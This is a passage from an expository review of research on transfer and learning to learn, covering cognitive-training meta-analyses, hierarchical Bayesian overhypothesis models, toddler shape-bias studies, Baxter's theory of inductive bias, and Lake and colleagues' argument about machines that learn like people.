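| Knowledge domain | Another statistics problem | The meaning of a medical screening result |
| Physical context | The same classroom | A clinic |
| Time | The same day | Several years later |
| Purpose | Another school exercise | A real decision about treatment |
| Social context | Alone, as before | With a family that disagrees |
| Form | Written, as before | A conversation |

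Even a small change on one dimension can be a useful test of transfer. Global Cognition, a website about thinking skills, gives the example of a pupil who learns to think critically while writing about literature and then has to write about history.

The other three dimensions concern what people learn and how researchers measure it. A person may have learned a fixed procedure or a general principle. Researchers may test for greater speed, greater accuracy or a better choice of method. Finally, the person may only have to carry out the skill, or may also have to remember it and recognise that it applies. Gick and Holyoak's hint changed only this last demand and raised the success rate from 20% to 92%.

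Barnett and Ceci concluded that looking for a single number for the size of far transfer is a mistake. They found substantial evidence for transfer under some conditions, but many important combinations of conditions had not been tested. Most research since then has still produced averages, partly because hundreds of studies have examined one kind of training.

### Brain training, chess and music

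Working memory is the ability to hold information in mind while using it, as in adding two numbers without writing them down. People with better working memory tend to do better on intelligence tests and at school, so many researchers and companies hoped that training it would improve both. To test this, researchers typically have participants practise memory tasks on a computer for a few weeks, then compare their gains with those of a control group.

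A passive control group does nothing new between the two tests, while an active control group spends the same amount of time as the trained group on some other activity. *Up, down, and all around?*, a recent training study, explains that an active group helps rule out differences in motivation and alertness, as well as the effects of taking a test twice. Researchers report the trained group's advantage as an effect size, measured in standard deviations. An advantage of 0.2 would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 58th.

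The benefit of working-memory training shrinks as the test becomes less like the practised task. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* summarises a meta-analysis that pooled results from 87 studies. Compared with active control groups, training had an effect size of about 0.8 on tasks identical or very similar to the practised ones, about 0.3 on other working-memory tasks, and less than 0.1 on average on tests of verbal and nonverbal ability, reading and arithmetic.

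*Can we enhance working memory?* puts the gain on untrained memory tasks lower, at 0.18, based on 52 comparisons with 3,737 participants. The gain was similar with active and passive control groups, so expectations probably don't explain it. Sala and Gobet's *Working memory training in typically developing children* also found that the more closely a memory test resembled the training, the larger the gain. *The cognitive and academic benefits of Cogmed* (Aksayli, Sala and Gobet, 2019) pooled 50 studies of a commercial programme marketed as having broader benefits, and found effects close to zero on tests of other abilities.

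Chess and music lessons last longer and teach a richer skill, but they have not produced much more transfer. In a 2016 meta-analysis, Sala and Gobet put the average benefit of chess lessons for children's school and thinking skills at about 0.34. But few of the studies had an active control group, and Sala (2017) lists chess among the failures of far transfer, along with teaching children the programming language LOGO to improve their reasoning. For music, Sala and Gobet (2020) found an effect of about 0.2 in studies with passive control groups and no random assignment, and about zero in better-designed studies.

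*Near and far transfer* reanalyzes Sala and Gobet's data on music and disputes their conclusion. It argues that they did not properly separate near from far transfer, and that they dropped near-transfer results from some comparisons but not others. The reanalysis found a significant benefit, but the manuscript leaves open whether music lessons cause far transfer at all, and whether the effect is large enough to matter.

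Sala, Aksayli and colleagues (2019), in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, pooled meta-analyses of working-memory training, chess, music, video games and games that combine exercise with mental tasks. The average far transfer was small or null before any correction, and zero after they allowed for placebo effects and for the tendency of journals to publish positive results. The differences between programmes and age groups were then no larger than chance would produce.

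Small samples also explain why earlier studies looked more promising. The typical group had about 20 people, which is enough to reliably detect only very large effects, of 0.8 or 0.9 standard deviations. Detecting a more realistic effect of 0.3 would take about 175 people per group. When a small study reports a significant benefit, that benefit is therefore likely to be exaggerated or due to chance.

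The lack of variation in results partly answers Barnett and Ceci, because results should differ by more than chance if far transfer occurred under some conditions and failed under others. But these studies mostly used standard tests given soon after training, so they varied the subject of the test much more than the place, purpose or delay.

More recent reviews still disagree about how firmly to rule out far transfer. Gobet and Sala (2023), in *Cognitive Training*, call the evidence against it "crystal-clear" and their colleagues' optimism unrealistic. *Toward a Science of Effective Cognitive Training* treats near transfer as settled and far transfer as still debated, and recommends more research on how training works. *Examining Working Memory Training for Healthy Adults*, which pools six meta-analyses, confirms a small benefit to working memory itself. *Cognitive transfer and durability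 of computerised cognitive training in older adults* reports that, in older people with mild memory problems, benefits on other tests were close to zero at least 12 weeks after training. But only four or five trials lasted that long, all of them had weaknesses, and they cannot rule out a modest effect.

### Action video games

The best evidence for a broader benefit comes from action video games, mostly fast shooting games in which players track several things at once and react quickly. In 2003 Green and Bavelier reported that people who practised such a game for ten hours improved more on tests of visual attention than people who practised Tetris, a slower puzzle game. Bavelier and colleagues later suggested that the games help players learn new tasks faster, rather than improving each of these abilities directly. Thorndike and Woodworth had left that possibility open.

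In 2014, Bavelier's group had people judge which way a faint striped pattern tilted while visual noise partly hid it. Regular players of action games started no better than other people but improved faster. In a 50-hour training study, action games also improved performance on this type of task in people who had not played them before. The training study is the stronger evidence, because regular players might simply have a talent for such tasks.

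In 2021 Zhang, Bavelier and colleagues trained people on either action games or other games, then gave both groups new tasks to learn over several sessions. The action-game group learned faster on a perceptual task and a working-memory task. A larger, preregistered follow-up again found an advantage. The researchers also measured participants' expectations, because people who believe that a game sharpens their reactions may try harder on the tests.

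Critics doubt how general the benefit is. Sala and colleagues note that attempts to replicate early findings about cognitive training, including Green and Bavelier's, have often found much smaller effects or none. Their pooled analysis did not find that action games worked better than other training. Bavelier's own group estimates the average effect size in training studies at about 0.3, well below the difference between habitual players and non-players.

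Part of this disagreement is about what to measure. The pooled analyses mostly compare one score before training with one after it, and a person who has become a faster learner may show little advantage on a first attempt. So Sala and colleagues' result is weaker evidence against the claim that training speeds up learning than against the claim that it improves abilities. But very few trials have measured how fast people learn, and the positive ones come largely from one network of researchers. The tasks on which people learned faster also draw on attention, which action games exercise heavily, so these results are not evidence that the games would make it easier to learn French.

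### Counting shared steps

In 1989 Singley and Anderson made the old idea of identical elements more precise. They described a skill as a set of if–then rules. For example, if the goal is to delete a word and the cursor is at the start of it, then press a certain key. Practice teaches the rules, and any that a new task shares with an old one need no further learning. In a simplified form,

$$\text{share of learning saved} = \frac{\text{rules of the new task already learned}}{\text{all rules of the new task}}.$$

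If whist takes 50 rules, bridge takes 100, and they share 40, a whist player would save 40% of the work of learning bridge, while a bridge player would save 80% of the work of learning whist. Singley and Anderson tested the theory with people learning to use text editors. People who knew one line-by-line editor learned another almost immediately, even though the commands differed. They had a smaller head start on an editor that showed the whole page. Both results roughly matched the predictions based on the number of shared rules.

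Under this account, learning can become easier over a series of tasks. A player learns more rules with each new card game, and some of them will be useful in the next game. But the benefit is limited, because every game also has rules of its own.

In 2013, Taatgen broke the rules down further, into tiny operations such as comparing two items or moving something into memory. These operations don't depend on the subject matter, so two tasks that look nothing alike can share sequences of them. After practice at switching between two simple tasks, Taatgen's computer model gets better at the Stroop test, in which people name the ink colour of a word like "red" printed in blue. People have shown the same improvement. Preparing for what comes next helps with both task switching and the Stroop test, so what looks like far transfer may be near transfer when tasks are compared by the steps they share.

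This view fits most of the training results. Practising one kind of memory task helps with similar tasks but does little for reading or arithmetic. Action games may help with new perceptual tasks because both require people to pick out what matters and ignore the rest. Such explanations are too easy if researchers identify the shared steps only after they have seen the transfer. Singley, Anderson and Taatgen reduce this risk by writing out the steps of each task in a working model. Gick and Holyoak's results are harder for the theory to explain. The general's plan and the tumour treatment shared their main idea, but most students did not use it until someone told them to look for it.

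### What is left of the general claim

Lansdell and Kording (2018) state in *Towards learning-to-learn* that learning many tasks seems to speed up learning in general. They also distinguish two kinds of learning to learn, which helps narrow this claim. A learner can acquire a better way of learning, which might help even with unrelated tasks, or can learn the structure of one family of tasks, as people did in the reaching experiments. The training studies give the second kind much more support. If ordinary practice also produced much of the first kind, some far transfer should have appeared in hundreds of trials, even though few of them measured the speed of learning directly.

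The claim that each new skill makes the next one easier is therefore wrong as a general rule for adults and school-age children. One skill makes another easier when the two share steps or a principle and the learner either notices the connection or can benefit without noticing it. A year of playing whist should make bridge easier to learn, but it should not make household budgeting much easier.

These studies cannot settle how people came to learn so quickly. Every participant already had years of experience with language, games and handling objects, and may have learned whatever is useful for nearly every task. If so, a few more weeks of practice would add little, even if the first few years had added a great deal.

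## Theory: how earlier tasks supply knowledge for a new one

If years of experience make people quick learners, it must teach them something they can use on new tasks. Hierarchical Bayesian models describe what this knowledge could be and how a learner could get it from earlier tasks. The computer scientist Jonathan Baxter calculated how much it could reduce the number of examples a learner needs. Both approaches assume that tasks are related, so they help explain both the benefits and the limits of transfer.

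### Bags of marbles

In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman imagined a stack of bags of marbles. Someone empties several bags and finds that some hold only black marbles and others only white. They then draw one black marble from a new bag. One marble is normally weak evidence about the rest of its bag, but after the earlier bags, it is reasonable to conclude that all the marbles in this one are black. Goodman called the belief behind this conclusion, that each bag holds marbles of a single colour, an overhypothesis. If each bag is a task, an overhypothesis is an inductive bias that a learner can carry from old tasks to a new one.

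*Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models* (Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum, 2007) turned the example into a calculation. A Bayesian learner begins with a prior, the probability it gives each hypothesis before it sees the data. In most Bayesian models of thinking, researchers choose a fixed prior. A hierarchical Bayesian model learns about particular things, such as the colours in each bag, while also learning the prior they share.

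For black and white marbles, the shared prior comes down to two numbers. The expected share of black marbles over the whole stack is *b*. The concentration, *a*, describes how mixed the bags are. When *a* is small, nearly every bag has a single colour. When *a* is large, every bag has about the same mixture as the stack as a whole. The learner treats a new bag as if it had already drawn *a* marbles from it, *ab* of them black. After one real black marble, the chance that the next is black is therefore

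$$P(\text{next is black}) = \frac{ab + 1}{a + 1}.$$

Suppose that *b* is 0.5. After drawing one black marble, a learner who expects one-colour bags (*a* = 0.1) puts the chance that the next marble from that bag is black at 1.05/1.1, or about 0.95. A learner who expects mixed bags (*a* = 10) puts it at 6/11, or about 0.55, barely above the 0.5 it was before the draw.

### What earlier bags teach

The learner does not know *a* at the start, but two marbles from the same bag are evidence about it. With *b* at 0.5, they match in colour about 95% of the time if *a* is 0.1 and 55% of the time if *a* is 10. If the learner starts out thinking these two values equally likely, one matching pair makes the small value 1.75 times as likely as the large one, and a matching pair from each of ten bags makes it about 270 times as likely (1.75 to the tenth power). A mixed pair is ten times as likely under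 the large value, so it offsets the evidence from about four matching pairs.

Kemp and colleagues had their model estimate both *a*, which could take any positive value, and *b*. After ten all-black bags and ten all-white ones, the model estimated from a single black marble that 99% of a new bag was black. A model with *a* fixed at 1 and *b* at 0.5 gave 75%, and would have given the same figure whatever the earlier bags contained.

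A single marble from a bag can't be compared with others from the same bag, so it provides no information about *a*. When Kemp and colleagues spread 64 marbles over different numbers of bags, their model learned most about bags in general from two marbles in each of 32 bags. Brief experience with many tasks may therefore be better for learning to learn than long practice at a few. This fits Riopelle's finding that monkeys need varied training problems.

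The model's estimates can also be more certain for bags in general than for any one bag. In one simulation, the model was given two marbles from each of 32 bags. Twenty-two pairs had one black and one white marble, five were all black and five were all white. The model's estimate of how much bags tend to mix colors was then fairly certain, but its estimates of what any particular bag contained were uncertain. Kemp and colleagues suggest that some abstract knowledge may look innate because children acquire it faster than the details it covers.

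Adults reason in a similar way about people. In 1983, Nisbett and colleagues asked participants to imagine meeting one brown-skinned, obese member of an unfamiliar island tribe. Participants estimated that most of the tribe had brown skin but that far fewer were obese. They often explained that skin colour varies little within a tribe, while weight varies a lot. Kemp and colleagues' model made the same distinction after they gave it data on 20 invented tribes with this pattern.

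An overhypothesis can also apply to things the learner has never seen. After drawing a green marble from a new bag, a learner who has concluded that each bag has one colour will expect more green marbles, while one who has concluded only that each bag is all black or all white will not know what to expect. Similarly, a child who hears one horse neigh will assume that other horses neigh, even if the child has never heard any animal make that sound.

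### When the new bag is mixed

Earlier tasks can interfere with a later one. Suppose a learner has settled on *a* = 0.1 after many one-colour bags, and the next bag is half black and half white. If the first marble is black, the learner is 95% confident that the second will be too, but the chance is only 50%. A learner with *a* = 1 would be 75% confident, which is closer to the truth.

The harm does not last long. If the second marble is white, the estimate for the third drops to 1.05/2.1, or 50%. A small *a* gives earlier bags a strong influence on the first guess and very little after that. The opposite mistake lasts longer. A learner who expects mixed bags, with *a* fixed at 10, must draw 100 black marbles in a row from an all-black bag to become as confident as the other learner is after one.

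People seem slower than this model to give up a bias that has stopped working. Most of Luchins's practised participants failed the first water-jar puzzle that the long method could not solve. The comparison is loose, because they had to find a new method as well as lose confidence in the old one. But a Bayesian learner that still gave simpler methods a low probability should have turned to them once the long method failed.

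### Teaching toddlers about shape

By age three, children who hear a name for an unfamiliar object usually apply it to other things of the same shape, whatever their colour or texture. Psychologists call this the shape bias. It is useful because many of the first nouns children learn, such as "cup" and "ball", refer to things that are alike in shape. Each name is like a bag of marbles, except that the objects in it have nearly the same shape and mixed colours.

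Smith, Jones and colleagues taught this bias to children at an age when it does not normally appear (*Object Name Learning Provides On-the-Job Training for Attention*, 2002). Eight 17-month-olds came in once a week for seven weeks and played with objects that had invented names, such as "zup" and "dax". There were four names, each used for two objects that had the same shape but differed in size, colour and texture. Another eight children of the same age had no training.

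An experimenter then held up an object, named it, and asked the child to find another with the same name. The child chose among three new objects, one matching the original in shape, one in colour and one in texture, so guessing would give the shape match 33% of the time. Trained children chose the shape match 88% of the time for the names they had practised and 70% of the time for completely new names and objects. Untrained children were close to chance on both tests, at 36% and 34%.

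Parents also filled in a checklist of the words their children could say, once at the start and again eight weeks later. Over that time, the trained children gained an average of 41.4 object names and the others 13.8. The groups did not differ in how many other words they learned, so the gain was limited to the kind of word that the training resembled. The experiment thus measured how fast children learned outside the laboratory, which hardly any of the training studies with adults did.

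The parents of trained children might have begun teaching more words at home, so Smith and colleagues ran a second experiment in which all 24 toddlers, in three groups of eight, had weekly sessions.

| What the children practised | Chose by the practised property, for familiar categories | Chose by shape, for new names |
|---|---|---|
| Names for pairs with the same shape | 66% | 65% |
| Pairs with the same shape, without names | 62% | 32% |
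| Names for pairs alike in colour or in texture | 67% | 34% |

All the groups learned about the objects they had practised with. Only the children who had learned names for same-shape pairs applied new names to other objects of the same shape, and their vocabulary of object names grew faster than that of the other groups. Attention from parents or experimenters alone cannot easily explain this result.

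Kemp and colleagues trained their model on the same kind of objects, and it also chose by shape for both familiar and new names. But the model does not fit the results for the group that practised without names. It requires only information about which objects belong together, so it should have learned the shape bias from that training too. Kemp and colleagues suggest that the children may not have realised that the two objects in each pair were of the same kind. *How Specific is the Shape Bias?* gives this some support, reporting that three-year-olds also used shape when asked for an object of the same kind, without hearing a name. But those children were much older than the toddlers in the training study.

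Attempts to speed up vocabulary growth with similar training have had mixed results. *Beyond the Shape of Things* describes infants who learned to group objects by function instead of shape and applied this to new names, but their vocabularies grew no faster than the control group's. The control children already preferred shape, which may have helped them just as much. Zuniga-Montanez and Krott (2024), in *Late Talkers can generalise trained labels by object shape similarities*, studied 14 children whose vocabularies were developing slowly. Those who had shape training used shape to generalise the names they had practised, but not unfamiliar names, and the training did not affect their vocabulary. However, Carvalho and Smith (2018), in *Week-long practice matching 2D objects by shape improves 3D shape bias*, report faster vocabulary growth after children spent a week matching shapes in an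 iPad game.

Toddlers can learn to sort objects by shape, but it is less certain that this speeds up their everyday learning, because the positive evidence comes mainly from small groups in one research network. *Examining the robustness and generalizability of the shape bias* pools 71 studies and confirms that the bias exists, but the results varied greatly between studies and there were strong signs that journals had favoured positive findings. The analysis found no reliable change in the bias with age, which fits poorly with the idea that children build it up gradually as they learn more names. However, large differences in procedure between the studies could have hidden such a change.

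### Choosing which earlier tasks apply

A child has to use the shape bias selectively, because "ball" applies to things of one shape but "sand" applies to a material in any shape. In a second model, Kemp and colleagues allowed for several kinds of category, each with its own values of *a* and *b*. They did not specify how many kinds there were or which categories belonged to each, though the model's prior favoured a small number of kinds.

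After seeing two examples from each of two solid and two non-solid categories, the model sorted the categories into two kinds. It then matched a new solid object by shape and a new non-solid one by material. Children can learn similar distinctions. Jones and Smith (2002) taught toddlers to apply names by shape and texture for objects with eyes, but by shape alone for objects without eyes.

The extension addresses part of the difficulty students had in Gick and Holyoak's experiment, where they knew a story about a fortress that could help them treat a tumour but did not think to use it. A learner with many past tasks must work out which of them the new one resembles. This is easy in the model because the modellers chose features such as solidity as inputs. The students had no such simple feature linking the fortress to the tumour.

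### How many examples a shared bias can save

Hierarchical Bayesian models explain how a learner might find a useful bias, but the marble example doesn't show how much experience this takes in general. *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2011; first published in 2000) addresses this question with a theory about sample sizes. In handwriting recognition, for example, each task might be to recognise one character, such as telling an A from everything else. First correcting for small rotations and shifts would help with every character, but the learner has to discover this step.

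Baxter describes the learner's bias as a hypothesis space, the set of rules it will consider. The learner starts with a family of these sets, sees examples of each of *n* tasks, and picks the set whose best rules make the fewest errors on average across the tasks. It can then search only that set when it meets a new task. If the learner has seen enough tasks and enough examples of each, its average error on new tasks from the same environment will, with high probability, be close to its average error on the old ones.

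For tasks that share features in a neural network, the number of examples needed per task grows roughly as

$$m \approx A + \frac{B}{n}.$$

Here *A* is the cost of learning one task when the learner already has the right bias, and *B* is the cost of finding the bias. *A* depends on the number of features, and *B* on the number of adjustable weights that produce them. Suppose that *A* is 20 and *B* is 1,000:

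| Tasks learned together | Examples per task | Examples in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,020 | 1,020 |
| 2 | 520 | 1,040 |
| 10 | 120 | 1,200 |
| 100 | 30 | 3,000 |

The learner needs the 1,000 examples only once, however many tasks share them. If it learned 100 tasks separately, it would need 102,000 examples instead of 3,000. Once it has a good bias, it needs only about 20 examples for a new task. These figures are illustrative, because the theory gives only the rate of growth, and the real numbers also depend on how accurate the learner must be. In Baxter's general result, halving the permitted error roughly quadruples the number of examples.

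The benefit of each extra task shrinks quickly. Adding a second task reduces the number of examples needed per task by 500, while going from 100 tasks to 101 reduces it by only about a tenth of an example. If people learn in a similar way, each new skill may make the next similar one easier to learn, but by less each time, until they reach a minimum amount of practice that earlier experience can't reduce. If the tasks share nothing, the *B* term gives no saving.

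Baxter's result also requires the number of tasks to grow in proportion to *B* to guarantee that the bias will suit *new* tasks. With a *B* of 1,000, that could mean about 1,000 tasks, so the 100 tasks in the table might be enough to learn those tasks but not to guarantee anything about the next one. This requirement may be far too strict in practice. Baxter and Bartlett trained a network on 400 Japanese characters, and its features were good enough to classify some 2,600 characters it had not seen, although the network had several hundred thousand weights. Baxter could not prove that so many tasks were necessary.

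Even when the conditions hold, the guarantee covers only the average error on new tasks. If that average is 2%, up to one new task in ten could still have an error of 20% or more. The learned bias may be wrong for some of these tasks, as with the mixed bag in the marble example. The theory also limits only the gap between the errors on old and new tasks. If none of the available hypothesis spaces suits the environment, the learner will do badly on both.

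Baxter's related chapter, *Theoretical Models of Learning to Learn* (2020; first published in 1998), discusses this approach alongside a hierarchical Bayesian one. The central assumption of both is that the learner lives in an environment of related problems. The two approaches are closely related. Wang points out that training a neural network on related tasks can be equivalent to hierarchical Bayesian inference, and researchers have interpreted a popular method called model-agnostic meta-learning in the same way.

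### No free lunch for learning to learn

The assumption that tasks are related is necessary as well as mathematically convenient, because the no-free-lunch argument, which averages over all possible problems, also applies to a learner that tries to benefit from earlier tasks.

If every possible way of filling the bags with black and white marbles is equally likely, the earlier bags don't help a learner predict the marbles in a new one. A learner might draw two marbles from each of ten bags, find that all ten pairs match, and then draw one black marble from an eleventh bag. For every filling in which the next marble from that bag is black, there is another that is identical except that this marble is white. The learner will therefore be right in exactly half the fillings whether they predict black or white.

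Kemp and colleagues' formula gives the same answer. For a learner who considers every filling equally likely, *a* is in effect infinitely large, so the chance that the next marble is black stays at *b*, or 50%, whatever the learner has drawn. Similarly, in Baxter's theory, if the only hypothesis space available is the set of all possible rules, the learner has no other space to choose, so experience with earlier tasks cannot reduce the number of examples it needs.

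Learning to learn can therefore help only if new tasks resemble old ones in a way the learner can use. Any bias that helps in one environment will hurt in another, so a gain from earlier tasks always depends on both the learner and the environment. From this theory, one would expect near transfer with little or no far transfer, which is what the training studies found.

### What the theories leave out

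Kemp and colleagues describe what an ideal learner should conclude, and do not claim that the brain carries out their calculations. A different mechanism could produce the same behaviour. In 2005 Colunga and Smith trained a simple neural network that learned a shape bias for solid objects and a material bias for non-solid ones, without separate levels for particular categories and general knowledge. Kemp and colleagues object that it is hard to tell what general knowledge such a network has learned, and that it compares how similar objects are, which is not always the same as judging whether they belong to one category. The experiments with toddlers do not settle which account is right.

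The theories also leave out much of what happens when people learn one task after another. Baxter's learner receives the examples from all its tasks together, and the marble model keeps a perfect record of every bag. Neither can forget an old task because of a new one, as Holton and colleagues' participants did with the plants. Baxter's theory counts the examples a learner needs but not the time it would take to search all the hypothesis spaces. It also covers only learners that see the correct answers, so it explains little about learning from rewards, as Harlow's monkeys did.

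The largest gap in the theory is that it doesn't explain where the hypothesis space comes from. Kemp and colleagues' model learns *a* and *b*, but the researchers had to supply the range of values these could take and a prior over them. For the shape bias, they also specified that shape, colour, texture and size are separate properties, and allowed for more shapes than appeared in the training. The model could therefore treat a new shape as a shape from the start. Smith and colleagues consider it an open question whether toddlers already represent shape separately or learn to do so by learning names.

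Kemp and colleagues propose adding levels until the knowledge at the top is simple enough that people could plausibly be born with it. Encouragingly, their results depended little on the exact value at the top of their model. Baxter makes a similar argument about the "hyper-bias", his term for the choice of which hypothesis spaces to include in the family. The designer still has to choose the hyper-bias, but this is often much easier than choosing the right bias directly, because the designer need only specify that some useful features exist and provide a flexible network to find them.

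Evolution may have supplied the knowledge people bring to a new task. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, notes that a person has far less than a million hours to learn everything, and suggests that evolution did the equivalent of training on a larger dataset beforehand. Wang describes one way this could work, the Baldwin effect. If animals that quickly learn a useful behaviour are more likely to survive, natural selection will favour genes that make the behaviour easier to learn. Hinton and Nowlan showed in a simulation that selection can favour faster learning in this way.

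Evolution does not remove the need for a starting bias, because it also generalises from past environments to future ones. Natural selection could make toddlers ready to notice shape, but this helps only because objects still keep their shapes.

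## The case Lake and colleagues made for machines that learn like people

Even a learner that improves with every task needs some knowledge to start from. In 2016 Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman, who study human thinking with computer models, asked what a machine would have to know to learn as people do. Neural networks had recently matched people at recognising objects in photographs and at playing some video games, and news reports often attributed this to the networks' likeness to the brain. The four researchers suspected that the networks were solving these problems differently from people.

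Lake and colleagues argue that people learn more than machines do from far fewer examples. A few examples cannot support such broad conclusions by themselves, so people must also rely on prior knowledge, some of which they acquire through learning to learn. The group concludes that a machine needs similar knowledge to learn as people do, and that learning to learn is one way to get it.

Lake and colleagues limit their conclusion to AI that takes people as its model. They accept that engineers can build useful AI without regard for human thinking, and mention a textbook's remark that human flight succeeded once inventors stopped imitating birds. A researcher who justifies meta-learning by citing human learning has already assumed that people are worth imitating.

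### More from less

Children learn about nine or ten new words a day from the time they begin to speak until the end of high school. A few examples of a hairbrush or a pineapple are often enough for a child to recognise others. ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs for training object-recognition systems, contains hundreds or thousands of pictures of each kind of object. The gap is wider in the board game Go. By the time the program AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, it had learned from at least 100 million games, most of them against itself. Lee had probably played about 50,000.

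People also learn richer concepts than networks do. After seeing one unfamiliar two-wheeled vehicle, a person can recognize others of the same kind, sketch a new version, name the main parts, and combine some of them with parts of other vehicles to invent a new one. A network trained to label vehicles can only label them. People can do the same with a new handwritten character, which is one of the paper's two test problems (the other is a video game). Lake and colleagues conclude that people build models of how things work, whereas most networks of the time learned patterns that predicted the right answer.

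Lake and colleagues limit their claim to the kinds of concepts that children learn as word meanings, and note that machines already did better than people at combing through financial or weather data.

The second step of the argument is the most secure, since the no-free-lunch theorems imply that anyone who generalises well from a few examples must have a bias that suits those examples. The third step is weaker, because people could have got that bias in ways other than learning to learn. Lake and colleagues call learning to learn "one way" people acquire prior knowledge and leave open how much of it comes from evolution.

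### What a learner should already know

Lake and colleagues propose five main ingredients for machines that learn like people. Two are kinds of knowledge that appear in infancy, intuitive physics and intuitive psychology, which they call "start-up software". The other three, compositionality, causality and learning to learn, help a learner build new models quickly.

By two months, infants expect objects to keep existing, to move along smooth paths and not to pass through one another. By about six months, they have different expectations for solids and liquids. This knowledge helps with new tasks because objects behave the same way in all of them. Lake and colleagues compare it to the software that simulates physics in a video game. Someone who can run such a simulation mentally can judge whether a tower of wooden blocks will fall and predict what would happen if two of the blocks were glued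 together or one were made of lead.

PhysNet, a neural network built by researchers at Facebook, learned to judge whether towers of two to four cubes would fall. It did as well as people on photographs of real towers and better than people on computer-generated ones. But it needed between 100,000 and 200,000 training scenes to learn this single task.

Intuitive psychology, the understanding that others have goals and beliefs, allows people to learn from someone else's experience. A child who watches a skilled player avoid the birds in a video game can infer that birds are dangerous without running into one. A learner that relied on visual cues would find such inferences hard. If one character blocks another's way to a box, people usually see this as hindering. But if the box holds something harmful that the second character doesn't know about, the same movement looks like help. A learner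 that relied on cues would need a new rule for every such twist, while one that represents goals and beliefs could work out each case.

Compositionality means building new ideas out of familiar parts. The unfamiliar two-wheeled vehicle has wheels, a platform, a post and handlebars, so someone who already knows those parts only has to learn how they fit together. With ten parts and four ways to attach one to another, a learner can describe 10 × 10 × 4 = 400 two-part objects. A learner that stored each object as a separate pattern would have to learn all 400.

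Causality refers to knowledge of the process that produces what the learner sees, such as the pen strokes that make a handwritten letter. Knowing the causes also lets a learner judge which features matter. Wood and money both burn, but people associate flammability more closely with wood because of how they use each.

Lake and colleagues take no position on whether people are born with these ingredients or learn them. They argue only that the ingredients are in place long before anyone tries to learn a new alphabet or video game.

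### Learning to learn, and its condition

Lake and colleagues describe three ways machines can learn to learn. A hierarchical Bayesian model can learn a prior that many concepts share, as with the bags of marbles. A neural network for recognising objects can share features across tasks, learning to detect edges, textures and parts from old objects and using the same detectors for new ones. A network can also learn its own update rule, the formula that determines how its weights change after an error. Researchers normally write this formula by hand, but a slow loop over many related tasks can find one that works well for tasks of that kind.

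A learner can carry over only what its representation of the old tasks can express. A whist player who thinks in terms of suits, tricks and trumps can use all three in bridge. A player who had memorised the best card to play in each of ten thousand whist positions might win just as often at whist, but would have little to use in bridge. This is why learning to learn depends on the other ingredients. Compositional knowledge comes in pieces that a learner can recombine, and causal knowledge is about processes that produce many different results.

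Lake and colleagues' main example is Bayesian Program Learning, their own program for learning handwritten characters. It represents a character as a procedure for drawing it, made up of strokes, the smaller movements within each stroke, and the relations between strokes. From practice with some alphabets, the program learns which movements are common and how much drawings of the same character tend to vary. A single example of a new character gives no information about this variation, so the program has to learn it from earlier characters, as with the marbles.

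The paper compares this with Actor-Mimic, a neural network that learned 13 Atari video games by imitating networks that already played them well, with about 18.5 hours of experience on each game. After one or two million frames of a new game (roughly 5 to 9 hours at 60 frames a second), it could reach scores that an untrained network might reach after four or five million (19 to 23 hours). But Lake and colleagues found, informally, that people could reach the same scores in a few minutes.

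Lake and colleagues therefore write that AI systems "might first need to adopt" more compositional and causal representations to gain the full benefit that people get from learning to learn. Training a network on many video games may not be enough by itself.

The word "might" is appropriate, because there was little evidence for the condition. The character program did well with compositional and causal representations, and the neural networks of the time did worse without them. But its designers had written some of the most useful structure into the program, and Lake and colleagues acknowledge that people might learn this structure and that a human-like machine should learn it too. The comparison is good evidence that these representations help, but much weaker evidence that a machine must have them *before* it learns from many tasks, since it could perhaps acquire them along the way.

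Others can easily leave out this condition when they cite the paper. Vanschoren omits it when citing the paper at the start of the survey to introduce methods for machines. Collins, Sucholutsky and colleagues, including Tenenbaum, cite the paper in *Building Machines that Learn and Think with People* (2024) for the statement that people improve their general ability to learn while they learn particular concepts and skills. They recommend structured representations as a separate item in the same list of ideas.

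Neither citation misreports the paper's claim about people, because the condition applies to machines. But omitting the condition matters when a writer uses the human ability as a reason to train machines on many tasks, because Lake and colleagues doubt that such training would be enough.

### Is the comparison fair?

A reviewer of an early draft objected that people and game-playing networks are not really solving the same task, because a new video game is the latest in a long series of related problems for a person, while the network starts from nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed and said this was another way of putting their own point, that people never start from scratch, "and that is the secret to their success".

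Some defenders of neural networks argue that a network trained on everything a person has experienced might learn new tasks as quickly as a person does. They add that evolution could count as an even longer period of training. Lake and colleagues reply that ordinary training may not be able to produce what evolution did, however much data there is. Training makes many small changes to a network's weights but keeps its overall design the same, whereas evolution also changed the design of the brain through millions of years of trial and error. Researchers try out new network designs too, but in 2016 they directed that search themselves. Lake and colleagues suggest either automating the search, which could be very slow, or giving machines something like an infant's knowledge from the start.

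Lake and colleagues accept in their reply that the comparison does not measure learning speed alone. It also cannot separate the effects of an inborn sense of objects, a childhood spent handling them, and skill at new games gained by playing earlier ones. Only the last is clearly learning to learn in Harlow's sense. The comparison is therefore much stronger evidence that people start with rich prior knowledge than that they acquired it by learning one task after another.

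### Learn the knowledge or build it in?

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the paper in 2017 with 27 commentaries and a reply from Lake and colleagues. Many commentators agreed that the ingredients were important but disagreed about where a machine should get them.

In one of the commentaries, *Building Machines that Learn and Think for Themselves*, nineteen researchers at the AI company DeepMind (Botvinick, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) accept that human-like learning needs rich internal models and prior knowledge. They want machines to acquire these for themselves, with as little hand-designed knowledge as possible. They argue that physics and psychology are unusual because designers can draw on existing sciences of both. Nobody has a comparable theory of ice skating, Japanese cuisine or ordinary conversation. Even a simple video game may involve a great deal of everyday knowledge,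 such as what cold water and polar bears are like.

Botvinick and colleagues also question whether building knowledge into a program avoids the need for experience. Lake and his co-authors had criticised a DeepMind network because it needed extensive training on other characters before it could draw new versions of a character it had seen once. But the designers of the rival program drew on years of their own experience with writing when they decided that it should build characters from pen strokes. Botvinick and colleagues see this experience as a form of training that the designers had instead of the program. The DeepMind network also worked on pictures of faces without any change to its design, whereas a program that uses pen strokes is specific to writing.

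Botvinick and colleagues want machines to start with some built-in assumptions. Networks for recognising images are already built on the assumption that an object is the same wherever it appears in the picture. Another network, designed to process objects and their relations, learned how physical systems move and could then handle numbers of objects that were not in its training data. These assumptions are general enough that the details can still be learned.

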